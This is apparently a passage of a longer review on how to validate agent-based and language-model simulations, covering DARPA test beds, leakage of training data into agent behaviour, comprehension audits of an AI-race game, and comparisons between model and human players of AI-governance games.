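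DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has measured how hard it is to infer causes from behaviour. In its Ground Truth programme, four teams built simulated worlds that covered urban life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. The builders knew the true causes because they had written the rules. Separate research teams, which could collect data and run experiments in these worlds, then had to map the causes, predict outcomes and recommend actions.

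*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck et al., 2022) reports results for the two research teams that took part throughout. At most 43% of the causal links they proposed were real, and they never found more than 27% of the links that existed. Between 4% and 75% of their predictions fell within the acceptable range, and between 25% and 100% of their recommendations were acceptable. In one round on urban life, the team led by Johns Hopkins University found 11% of the causal links and got 4% of its predictions in range, yet all its recommendations were acceptable. It's therefore possible to give good advice about a system without understanding it, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests used different questions and differed in difficulty.

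The research teams had suggested that more data would help. Naugle and colleagues found no evidence that it did, though with so few teams and worlds the analysis had little statistical power. A third team received everything the simulations had produced. Compared with its results on smaller datasets, it did as well or better on disaster response and worse on financial governance. *Does big data serve policy?*, another paper from the project, concludes that to serve policy, computational social science would have to tolerate more failure and uncertainty than current institutions support. An analyst who tries to infer laboratories' motives from their release dates faces the same task with much less data, and cannot run experiments or check the conclusions against a known correct answer.

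### Rebuilding a model from its description

A simulation can match the data because of a programming error or an assumption that its published description leaves out. The main check on this is independent re-implementation, in which another team writes its own program from the description and compares the output. Radax and Rengs (2009) did this for a 1998 model by Joshua Epstein in which agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Their version behaved similarly in general, but statistical tests showed that the numbers agreed only in part, which pointed to unstated assumptions in the original. Because several features of the description were ambiguous, they generated many versions with different readings and tested which were equivalent to Epstein's. Janssen encountered a similar problem with Artificial Anasazi, whose published description suggests monthly steps although the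 code runs year by year.

The best-known lesson concerns Robert Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms, in which twenty agents repeatedly get the chance to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Any agent that sees the cheating can punish the cheater, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2. Agents differ in boldness, their willingness to cheat, and in vengefulness, their willingness to punish. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies and the least successful leave none. Because punishers lose points, agents tend to stop punishing, and the norm against cheating collapses.

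Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see cheating and don't punish it. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each. The norm against cheating held in all five runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations they got his result, with the norm in place in almost every run, but the norm usually collapsed later. When cheating is rare, agents seldom have to punish anyone, so vengefulness can drift downwards without consequence until a bold agent appears and too few others are willing to punish it.

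The conclusion also depended on other assumptions. The norm collapsed sooner when Galan and Izquierdo cut the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001, and when they divided the costs and penalties of the metanorm by ten, which they considered more realistic. It also collapsed quickly under another reasonable rule for choosing which agents reproduce. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost every run, because more frequent cheating gave agents more opportunities to catch and punish those who ignored it. Galan and Izquierdo don't blame Axelrod, since nobody in 1986 had the computing power for such tests. They also confirmed his other finding, that the norm collapses without a metanorm.

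Re-implementation can show that a result doesn't come from one team's code. In this case the code was fine, but the conclusion didn't hold because five short runs couldn't support a claim about lasting cooperation. A generation in Axelrod's model has no fixed length in years, so it's hard to decide how many generations are enough. A regulator might reasonably care about the next 40 three-month rounds of the licensing simulation and ignore the next million. But if the simulated laboratories kept a safety pledge for eight rounds, that would support a claim about only two years. A team re-implementing a language-model simulation should write its own prompts as well as its own engine, because wording can change a result as much as code can.

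### Predicting new data

A modeller who predicts events that haven't happened yet can't tune the simulation to them, even unconsciously. DARPA's SocialSim challenge applied this test. Teams received 30 months of data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and used agent-based simulations to predict activity in the following months. The predictions covered about 3 million people and 6 million code repositories.

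The premise of such a challenge is that simulated individuals can reproduce the behaviour of a whole community. Blythe, Ferrara and colleagues (2019), in *The DARPA SocialSim Challenge*, built six types of agent, using methods that ranged from statistics on past activity to models of future interactions. Across a wide range of measures, the most successful type was broadly the one in which each agent drew its actions and target repositories from a fixed probability distribution, without modelling any reasons for acting. The more elaborate types generally did worse.

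Any LLM-agent simulation should have to beat a baseline like this before its designers credit the language model with insight. But the habit model would be useless for the licensing question, because its laboratories would keep training at the old rate whatever the law required. It predicts well when nothing important changes. Policy analysts need to predict the effects of a change, so a period in which the rules changed is a more relevant test.

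### What the language model has already read

These tests assume that the simulated actors don't know how events turned out. Unlike a rule-based laboratory, a language model may have trained on thousands of articles about 2023. If a simulation replays that year and the agents do what the real companies did, recall and a sound model of the companies would explain the match equally well. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) summarises evidence that this kind of leakage is widespread and hard to detect. Audits of popular question-answering benchmarks have found leakage levels from 1% to 45%, and filters that look for matching text can miss paraphrased or translated material.

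Training data can leak theories into a simulation as well as facts. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to an experiment on social conventions. The experiment paired language models at random and had each choose a label, such as F or J. Both gained 100 points if the labels matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Over many rounds, whole populations settled on one label, although no agent saw anything beyond its own games. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory. Most recognised a coordination game and identified the best move after a match, which is to repeat the same label. Many also predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing a textbook result, which an observer could not distinguish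 from forming a convention.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their experiment in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When questioned, the models always described a game against a single partner rather than a population. If each agent had kept its first successful label, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different labels, making general agreement harder. Small groups of agents committed to another label could overturn an established convention, and some populations of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, switched without any such group. It's hard to see how a memorised outcome would produce these reversals.

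The reply is persuasive for this game, because no textbook determines whether F or J should win. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the game partly for that reason. They concede that leakage may be an obstacle in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models' answers attributed their choices to the published literature. An AI race is more like the ultimatum game, because there is a large literature on arms races.

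Real executives have also read about arms races. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. Some borrowing from theory by LLM agents may therefore be realistic, but a modeller would need evidence from real AI labs to know how much.

### Keeping the answer out of the test

The most direct remedy is to test the simulation on events after the training cutoff, the date the model's training data end. For example, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Modellers could take a language model with a cutoff in early 2026, block its web access, give the agents only documents from before 1 September, and count how often each simulated company signs.

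The model couldn't have learned about the signing in training, but the documents might reveal the outcome if they included reports of negotiations. The modellers also know who signed and could adjust the prompts, perhaps unintentionally, until the same companies signed in the simulation. And the accord is only one event, so a simulation in which every company signs whatever the White House proposes would do very well. To catch this flaw, the test would have to include agreements that companies refused to sign.

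Modellers could use older events, of which there are many more, if they disguised them by renaming the companies, moving the story to another industry and changing the dates. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that this is enough, because they expect a model to recognise the structure of a game even if its labels are unusual characters. The history of the AI industry has many more recognisable features than a game with two labels. To check the disguise, modellers can ask the language model which real event the scenario resembles. A correct answer invalidates the test, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the disguise worked, because the model may reproduce a pattern without naming its source.

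Changing a fact that ought to change the outcome would be more informative. For example, the test could add heavy fines for breaking an older voluntary agreement that every invited company signed. Some of the simulated companies should then hesitate or ask for exemptions. If they all sign as readily as before, either the agents ignore fines or the model is repeating what actually happened. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, but then somebody has to show that people play it the same way as the agents.

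Registering predictions in advance protects against both the model's memory and the modeller's hindsight. Le and colleagues have done this with 68 forecasts about pending AI measures. The registration should fix the model version, the prompts, the number of runs, the rule for combining runs into one forecast, and the simple baseline the forecast has to beat. If a team leaves any of these open, it can still choose whichever version looks best once the outcome is known. The method is slow, and a committee that votes in March can't wait for a result in January. It also doesn't resolve equifinality, since both simulations of safety spending would correctly predict a further fall if secrecy and competition both increased again.

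### From believable agents to a correct group

Some LLM-agent studies avoid these difficulties by testing only whether each agent behaves believably. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, find that papers often use such evidence to support claims about the group. They also distinguish reproducing a phenomenon from explaining it. One of their examples, from the philosopher Carl Craver, is that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

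Zhao and colleagues propose a four-level scale of plausibility. To get beyond the level of mere reproduction, a modeller has to define the phenomenon and state which parts of the simulation correspond to which causes in the world. This may be unnecessary for forecasts of familiar situations, because past accuracy can be enough evidence. For a new intervention such as a licence, there is no past accuracy to rely on, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a model without a plausible mechanism can't be used to test it.

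Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, review how errors in individual agents grow or change once the agents interact. Even small errors can have a large effect. Suppose that four laboratories agree to pause, each complies in 95% of quarters, and a single breach restarts the race. For the pause to last two years, all four must comply in all eight quarters. If their decisions are independent, the probability of this is 0.95³², or about 19%. If the simulated laboratories comply in only 90% of quarters, an error of five percentage points, the simulation would put the probability at about 3%.

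Making each agent perfectly accurate wouldn't solve the problem either. If all four agents run on the same language model, they may tend to comply or defect together. In the extreme case, they always make the same choice, and the pause survives with a probability of 0.95^8, or about 66%. That is more than three times too high, even though each simulated laboratory complies at exactly the right rate. Interviewing the agents individually would therefore not reveal the error.

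Taillandier and colleagues recommend that research on causes use only hybrids, in which language models handle limited tasks inside an explicit rule-based simulation. They think there is currently no good basis for using unconstrained language models to forecast a policy's effects precisely, but leave open whether better models could change that. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes agents seem credible even though nobody has properly tested their behaviour. In a licensing study, for example, accurate chip prices and electricity costs could have this effect.

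In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested group behaviour directly, in two stages. They first searched for the simplest agent design that reproduced the results of published experiments on people, then used it to predict results under conditions the original experiments hadn't included. All the agents used GPT-4o.

In one experiment, a bystander sees a player keep $10 instead of sharing it and can pay $2 to reduce that player's winnings by $6. Another participant then decides how much to entrust to the bystander. People entrust more to bystanders who punished, and those bystanders return a larger share. The simplest agents punished every time, so there were no non-punishers for comparison. When agents were given personas, some didn't punish, but agents still entrusted similar amounts to both groups. After Cross and colleagues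 prompted agents to consider the other player's thoughts and intentions, they sent 22% more to punishers. Punishers also returned more, as in the human study.

The other experiment was a public goods game. Four players decide how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each player earns the most by keeping their own money. In some versions players could gossip about one another, and in one version they could also vote to exclude someone. Cross and colleagues looked for six effects from the human study. The design from the punishment experiment reproduced three. It did not reproduce the gradual decline in contributions in the basic game and the gossip-only game, or people's extra cooperation when exclusion is possible. When also prompted to think strategically about long-term earnings, the agents reproduced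 every effect except the decline in the gossip-only game. A prompt about emotions didn't help.

The score of three out of six is more informative than the later five out of six, because the researchers had settled on the first design before trying it on the public goods game. They revised the design after seeing what was missing, so the higher score is a calibration result, although the revised design still reproduced the punishment experiment. Both human studies may well have been in GPT-4o's training data, since they appeared in 2014 and 2016.

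In the second stage, 64.8% of agents punished when later players would learn of it, compared with 48.9% when the decision stayed private. Cross and colleagues attribute this gap of 16 percentage points to concern for reputation, which may be right for GPT-4o with these prompts. Adding a discussion before each round of the public goods game raised contributions by about 7% over the version with gossip and exclusion. However, the paper has no human data on the new conditions. The direction of the reputation effect was fairly easy to predict, because earlier research had found that people cooperate more when others are watching. The size of the gap is a riskier prediction, and Cross and colleagues name a test with human participants as the most immediate way to strengthen their work.

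## Checking that agents understand the rules: an AI development race

A language-model agent can match a human result without understanding the game it is playing. If it misreads the payoffs, it will still return a valid move, the engine will process it, and the run may look sensible. Pham and colleagues therefore check that the game works and that a model can apply its rules before they interpret any choices. Their test case is a simplified race between AI companies, which people have also played for money.

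### The race game

In every round, two companies choose at the same time between Safe development, which takes them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which takes them 1.5. Each company also earns points that depend on both moves:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

In any single round, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with a probability of 0.2, so the average length is nine rounds and the players never know which round will be the last. The company further ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each company gets 50 if they are tied.

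The cost of Unsafe moves comes at the end, when the winner (or each company in a tie) suffers a setback with probability

*q* = cap × (number of Unsafe moves ÷ number of rounds).

A setback wipes out everything the company has earned, including the prize. The cap is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the version of the game. A company that finishes behind gets no prize but can't suffer a setback, however recklessly it played.

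Suppose a race lasts exactly nine rounds. If both companies always play Safe, each earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, a total of 59. If both always play Unsafe, each earns 18 + 50 = 68 points but loses them all with a probability equal to the cap. The expected payoff is 61.2 at a cap of 0.1, 27.2 at 0.6 and 6.8 at 0.9. A company that always plays Unsafe against a rival that always plays Safe wins the whole prize and can expect 109.4, 48.6 or 12.2 points at the three caps, while its rival gets 5.4.

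If each company had to choose one move for the whole race, Unsafe would be the better choice at a cap of 0.1, whatever its rival did. At the two higher caps, each company would do best to match its rival, so it would be stable for both to be safe or both to be unsafe.

But companies can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which makes the best plan harder to find. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a company that plays Unsafe once and Safe eight times finishes half a step ahead and earns 10.4 points from the rounds plus the whole prize. Even at a cap of 0.9, its setback probability is only 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, so it can expect 99.4 points, compared with 59 if it always plays Safe. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a company that plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points with no risk of a setback. At a cap of 0.9,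 this is better than the 6.8 points it could expect from a tie. An agent needs more than the payoff table to find either plan, because it has to combine position, payoff and risk.

### The engine and the comprehension questions

The audit has four levels, starting with the engine. The engine does the scoring, so a language model's bad arithmetic can't corrupt the results directly. Hand calculations like those above can test the engine. If nine rounds of mutual safety produce anything other than 59 points each, it has a bug. Pham and colleagues also store every prompt, reply, state change and random seed, so others can trace a strange result to its source.

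The second level is whether the model understands the task. Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 41 questions about the race, in several forms, and collected 685 outputs. The model recalled rules correctly 97.4% of the time and always found the right entry in the payoff table. Its accuracy fell to 53.3% on scoring the end of a race, 37.0% on reconstructing the current state, 22.2% on predicting how a move would change the state, and 16.7% on calculating an expected payoff.

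The model was weakest on questions about where each move would lead and what it would be worth, which a good choice between Safe and Unsafe depends on. A researcher who had asked only about the rules would have concluded that the model understood the game. Arithmetic accounted for some of the difficulty. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6% when the question included a verified calculation, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Rewording a question changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, although it changed whether the answer was correct in only three.

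Only this small model took the audit, so its scores are no guide to how well Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3 Flash would do on it. But models also did better on rules than on tracking events in other small tests. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of how populations of agents change their conventions, reports a comprehension test on Phi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. All four nearly always correctly identified the allowed actions and the current round. When asked how many times a player had chosen a particular action, they were right between 68% and 97% of the time. Designers can avoid this problem by having the engine count the actions and put the total in the prompt.

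### Knowing the better choice and making it

Even a perfect score on expected payoffs wouldn't show that an agent uses them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether five newer models do so in a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep whatever they haven't paid in. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all of it with probability *p*.

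A player who pays 2 in every round and reaches the target keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each player can expect 40 × (1 − *p*) units, which is 36 at a risk of 0.1 and 4 at a risk of 0.9. Paying is worthwhile for the group only when the risk is above one half. When asked separate questions that didn't affect the game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the better plan and changed their answer as the risk changed, but in the game they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk.

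Extreme caution could explain this, because a player who dreads losing everything might pay to remove even a small risk, but it can't explain why four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero. They contributed between 18 and 37 of their 40 units on average, although paying at zero risk protects nobody and only reduces the player's savings. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. Huynh and colleagues then rewrote the prompt in neutral language and told each agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, but Grok 4.20's hardly changed.

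The original prompt never stated the player's goal, so some models may have paid because they assumed they were supposed to cooperate. Similarly, in a licensing simulation, a laboratory agent that isn't told what its company wants may act like a helpful assistant. The designers could test for this by including a plainly pointless option, such as a licence that costs money and has no legal effect, and counting how many simulated laboratories buy it.

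### The same race described differently

The third level of the audit checks whether agents' choices stay the same when the description changes but the game doesn't. Pham and colleagues report two such tests, and neither is conclusive.

One test added a decision card to the prompt that showed how each combination of moves would affect the agent's immediate payoff, progress and risk. The agent could have worked out everything on the card from the rules. Agents played Unsafe 52.0% of the time in 30 races without the card (95% confidence interval 48.0% to 55.9%) and 60.8% of the time in 30 matched races with it (51.2% to 67.9%). The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Only 3.3% of first-round decisions changed. Most of the gap appeared in later rounds, as small differences changed the history that agents were responding to.

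If the effect is real, the card may have caused it by improving agents' arithmetic or by drawing their attention to immediate gains, which always favour Unsafe. Average earnings were almost identical, at 42.8 points without the card and 42.2 with it, so there's no sign that the card helped agents play better.

The other test replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, since a model trained to avoid harm might choose "Safe" for its name and ignore the payoffs. The researchers also told the story of the race in eight ways and compared each version with an abstract one. When P meant Safe, six of the comparisons showed a difference, and the largest gap in Unsafe play was 34 percentage points. None showed a difference when Q meant Safe, although the rules and payoffs were the same.

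This result doesn't establish that the letters mattered, because their meaning alternated between odd and even repetitions. An apparent effect of the letters could really be a difference between repetitions. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, with 12.5% accuracy on updating the state and 17.2% on scoring the end of the race. Pham and colleagues conclude only that the output depended on the description. They don't interpret it as strategy, because an agent that can't follow the game may be choosing for reasons unrelated to winning.

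They also replayed single decisions from saved positions, so that a changed answer couldn't affect later rounds. The largest gap in these replays was 16.7 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the replays show that a description can change an agent's choice even when the history stays the same.

### How people played the race

The fourth level compares agents with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, to play in pairs as rival companies. Both researchers later worked on the language-model version. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. Participants had five attempts to pass a comprehension test, and 27 failed and had to leave. Many others ran out of time or dropped out, leaving 340 who finished.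 The main statistical analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a cap of 0.9 than at 0.6. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants played Unsafe 56% of the time at both caps, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did so.

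Fernández Domingos and Han added the 0.1 cap after seeing that early participants weren't behaving as their original model predicted. People played Unsafe 64% of the time at this cap, significantly more than at the higher caps in a simple comparison. However, they collected these data later and from a different mix of people. About 69% of participants at the 0.1 cap were South African, compared with 23% at 0.6 and 43% at 0.9. The differences between caps were no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics and left out the first round. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

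The better-known findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that people responded to their rival's moves. In a model without interactions between the variables, the odds of an Unsafe move were more than twice as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. The result was less certain in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the effect for players who had just played Safe narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). People who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

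The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant when the regression included the player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without it (*p* = 0.113). Unsafe moves also put a player ahead, so reckless players will often be in the lead, which can hide any tendency of trailing players to take more risks. The paper notes that its regressions show associations, not causes.

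The instructions also gave participants the wrong average length for the race, ten rounds instead of nine. The error probably made little difference, but it shows that an audit should cover the instructions as well as the code.

### Newer models against people

Before comparing models with people, Pham and colleagues checked that they had processed the human data correctly by rerunning the main regression. Their results almost exactly matched the published ones, with a coefficient of 0.606 for the rival's last move, compared with 0.607 in the original. They then compared 340 human players with seven newer models, using 60 sequences of play from each model. The table omits one of the seven, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which resembled the two Gemini models shown. Unsafe rates are for the first five rounds, and the last four columns show how many players fitted each of four human types.

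| Players | Unsafe rate | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Catch-up players | Persisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 77.5% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 51.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 1.7% | 78.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
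| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

The researchers found the four types by grouping people according to their first move, their overall rate of Unsafe play, and how they responded to their rival, their position and their own last move. Most models showed only two or three of the four types. GPT-5-nano almost always played as a cautious starter. The Gemini models produced hardly any cautious starters and no persisters. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also produced no persisters. The boundaries between the groups are blurred, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that some models lack whole types.

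A simulation with one model playing every laboratory could therefore leave out a type of competitor found among people. If the missing type is the cautious starter, the simulation may greatly overstate how much recklessness a licence would need to correct. Mixing several models would widen the range, but the proportions would then depend on which models the designer chose.

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average and is the only model in the table to cover all four types. But it doesn't seem to respond to the same things as people. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move from five facts about the race, and measured how much each fact contributed. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. It accounted for 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model played Unsafe less than half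 as often as people did. If a policy worked by making rivals' safety efforts visible, a simulation using GPT-5.4-nano might underestimate its effect.

These percentages can also mislead. Claude Opus 5's figure for the rival's last move was 43%, which looks almost human, but the model played Unsafe nearly every time at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. Its rival was another copy of the same model, so the rival's last move revealed which cap was in force.

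The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the people had passed a comprehension test and the seven models hadn't taken the 685-answer audit. If GPT-5-nano plays cautiously, it may be weighing the risks or it may have misunderstood them, and we can't tell which from its moves alone. The people were also paid volunteers competing for £2, not a sample of AI executives.

Designers might try to add variety by giving agents different attitudes to risk. When Pham and colleagues did this, moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk attitudes had almost no relationship with play. Personas would therefore add variety through a strong effect that is absent from the human data.

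The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. These figures don't isolate the effect of competition, because the payoffs also change with the number of companies. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 4/*N* − 1 points per round, where *N* is the number of companies. That is 1 point with two companies, nothing with four and a loss of 0.2 with five. An increase in Unsafe play could therefore come from the falling reward for safety rather than the number of rivals. A better test of competition would keep the payoff per company constant as companies are added.

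### A game with a regulator

Unlike the race, the game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* includes a government. Its three players each make one choice: a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. The study ran the game with GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old, and compared the results with an earlier mathematical model.

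That model comes from *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), and its predictions follow from the payoffs. The regulator receives 4 points in funding whenever the user adopts AI, and enforcing the rules costs it 0.5 points. If the developer complies, the regulator earns 3.5 points by enforcing and 4 by doing nothing, so enforcement tends to disappear. The developer then has no reason to pay for safety, and the user stops adopting AI unless even an unsafe system is worth having.

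There are two ways to fix this. A government can reward regulators for catching offenders, which helps when unsafe AI isn't too harmful. Or users can make their trust conditional, refusing to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. Under conditional trust, a regulator that does nothing gets no funding, so enforcement earns it 3.5 points instead of 0. But if enforcement costs 5 points, the regulator loses 1 point by doing its job and gives up. Alalawi and colleagues therefore predict that conditional trust will lead to safe development only when enforcement costs little.

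In single-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on the two language models. GPT-4o agents became more trusting and more compliant, whether enforcement was cheap or expensive. Mistral Large agents mostly stopped trusting, complying and enforcing at both costs. GPT-4o therefore matched the theory when enforcement was cheap, and Mistral Large when it was expensive. Neither result is good evidence of strategic reasoning, because a model that gives much the same answer in both situations will match the theory in one of them.

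The results changed again when the agents played ten rounds. With GPT-4o, cooperation among developers and regulators started high and then declined, and the results moved closer to the theory. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered. A policymaker asking whether publishing regulators' records would build trust would get different answers depending on the model and the number of rounds.

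The paper suggests two explanations for the departures from theory. The models may have absorbed mistrust of institutions from their training data, or they may capture features of real behaviour that the theory leaves out. It also mentions that language models can make mistakes in mathematics. If a model has misread the payoff table, researchers should discard its answer, but if it has captured something real about public trust, its answer might be more useful than the theory's. Comprehension questions like those in the race audit could test for misreading. Deciding between the other two explanations would require data on real users and regulators.

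### When play departs from the theory

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the race, and it shows why a mismatch with theory can be hard to interpret. The model contains a population of players with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. Players compare their earnings with those of others and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If another player earns *d* points more, the probability of copying that player is

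1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where β measures how strongly people respond to success. Now and then, a player also switches strategy at random.

With β set to 2, the model predicts Unsafe play 99.2% of the time at a cap of 0.1, 98.0% at 0.6 and 1.9% at 0.9. When Pham and colleagues ran the race with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and described it as a technology race, the agents never played Unsafe at any cap. Human participants did not show the predicted sharp drop either, playing Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. At the highest cap, a simulation that matched the theory would have been wrong about the human participants by about 54 percentage points.

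The evolutionary theory fits the human data best with a much smaller β, 0.01, and more random switching. At a β of 2, a player almost always copies someone who earns 5 points more, but at 0.01 the probability is about 51%. The theory therefore gives a range of predictions, and the sharpest ones depend on an assumption about learning that doesn't describe these participants well.

Even the number of players can change the prediction. Huynh and colleagues applied the same kind of copying process to the five models in their shared-danger game. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to the others in its group. At moderate and high risk, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed its fair share, once the population reached seven or eight. Frontier AI has few leading laboratories, so a modeller would have to justify the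 population size before using either result as a benchmark.

A more basic mismatch is that an evolutionary model describes which strategies survive many rounds of copying, whereas a language-model simulation records what prompted agents do in one short race. The agents don't copy successful players from other races, and nothing removes the strategies that do badly. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the mismatch as a limit on the comparison, not as a failed test of the agents.

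Theory can still serve as a check, and a departure from it counts for more when the prediction needs fewer assumptions. An agent told to maximise its own earnings that still pays into a pool when there's no risk has made a mistake, whatever it believes about the other players. A choice between Safe and Unsafe at a cap of 0.6 is much harder to judge, because the best move depends on what the rival will do. Someone testing a licensing simulation could start with cases of the first sort, such as one where a licence is free and instant and the fine for training without it would bankrupt any laboratory. If the simulated laboratories still skip the application, the problem lies in the prompt, the parser or the model, and the designers should fix it before studying harder cases.

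## Comparing LLM players with the human decision-makers they represent

An agent can follow the rules perfectly and still play nothing like the people it represents. To check, researchers must first decide which people to ask, then give those people and the models the same decisions and compare the results.

### Which people to compare with

If the agents are members of the public deciding whether to use an AI system, a sample of the public is the right comparison, and researchers can recruit one cheaply. If the agents are inspectors or security officials, the comparison group needs similar training and experience. A comparison group is harder to find for the licensing simulation, whose agents stand for the heads of a few laboratories and one regulator. These people are too few to sample and probably too busy to take part in a study.

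In practice, researchers recruit the people they can get. The human players in the AI race game were online volunteers, and two studies of international crises used business students and national security experts. The experts were probably closest to the people who make such decisions, but everyone was playing a role. A student who plays Russia in a classroom exercise is also simulating the Russian government, so a model that makes the same choices has only matched another simulation. None of these studies compared different kinds of human players in the same game, so they can't show how much the choice of players matters.

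Because there are so few laboratories, one unusual executive can decide the result. The best evidence about an executive is probably their own record, such as past decisions to delay a release or rush one out. Former colleagues could also play the executive in a game or review the agent's moves, although their approval would only establish face validity.

### When one agent stands for an organisation

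A laboratory's decision may emerge from an argument between its chief executive, safety team, lawyers and investors. A simulation that represents each laboratory with a single agent replaces that argument with one set of preferences, which can change the result even if those preferences are a fair average of everyone's.

Suppose a laboratory's board has three equal factions and three options: apply for a licence, delay the training run, or train abroad. The safety faction prefers the licence, then delay, then going abroad. The cautious investors prefer delay, then going abroad, then the licence. The commercial faction prefers going abroad, then the licence, then delay. Two of the three factions therefore prefer the licence to delay, two prefer delay to going abroad, and two prefer going abroad to the licence. This cycle is the Condorcet paradox, which Wu and colleagues give as an example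 of a group outcome that no average of individual preferences can explain. If the board votes on two options at a time, with the winner facing the third, the result depends on the order. The board chooses the licence if it first votes between delay and going abroad, but it chooses to train abroad if it first votes between the licence and delay. A single agent with a consistent ranking would choose the same option in any order.

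A modeller can ask one model for the organisation's decision, ask it to write out the internal discussion before deciding, or represent each member with a separate agent. Researchers have compared the first two approaches with real teams.

### Expert teams in a crisis near Taiwan

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds. The participants formed 48 teams and played officials advising the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which a US carrier group faces a large number of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and each team had to choose a response. Teams had 21 possible actions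 across the two moves.

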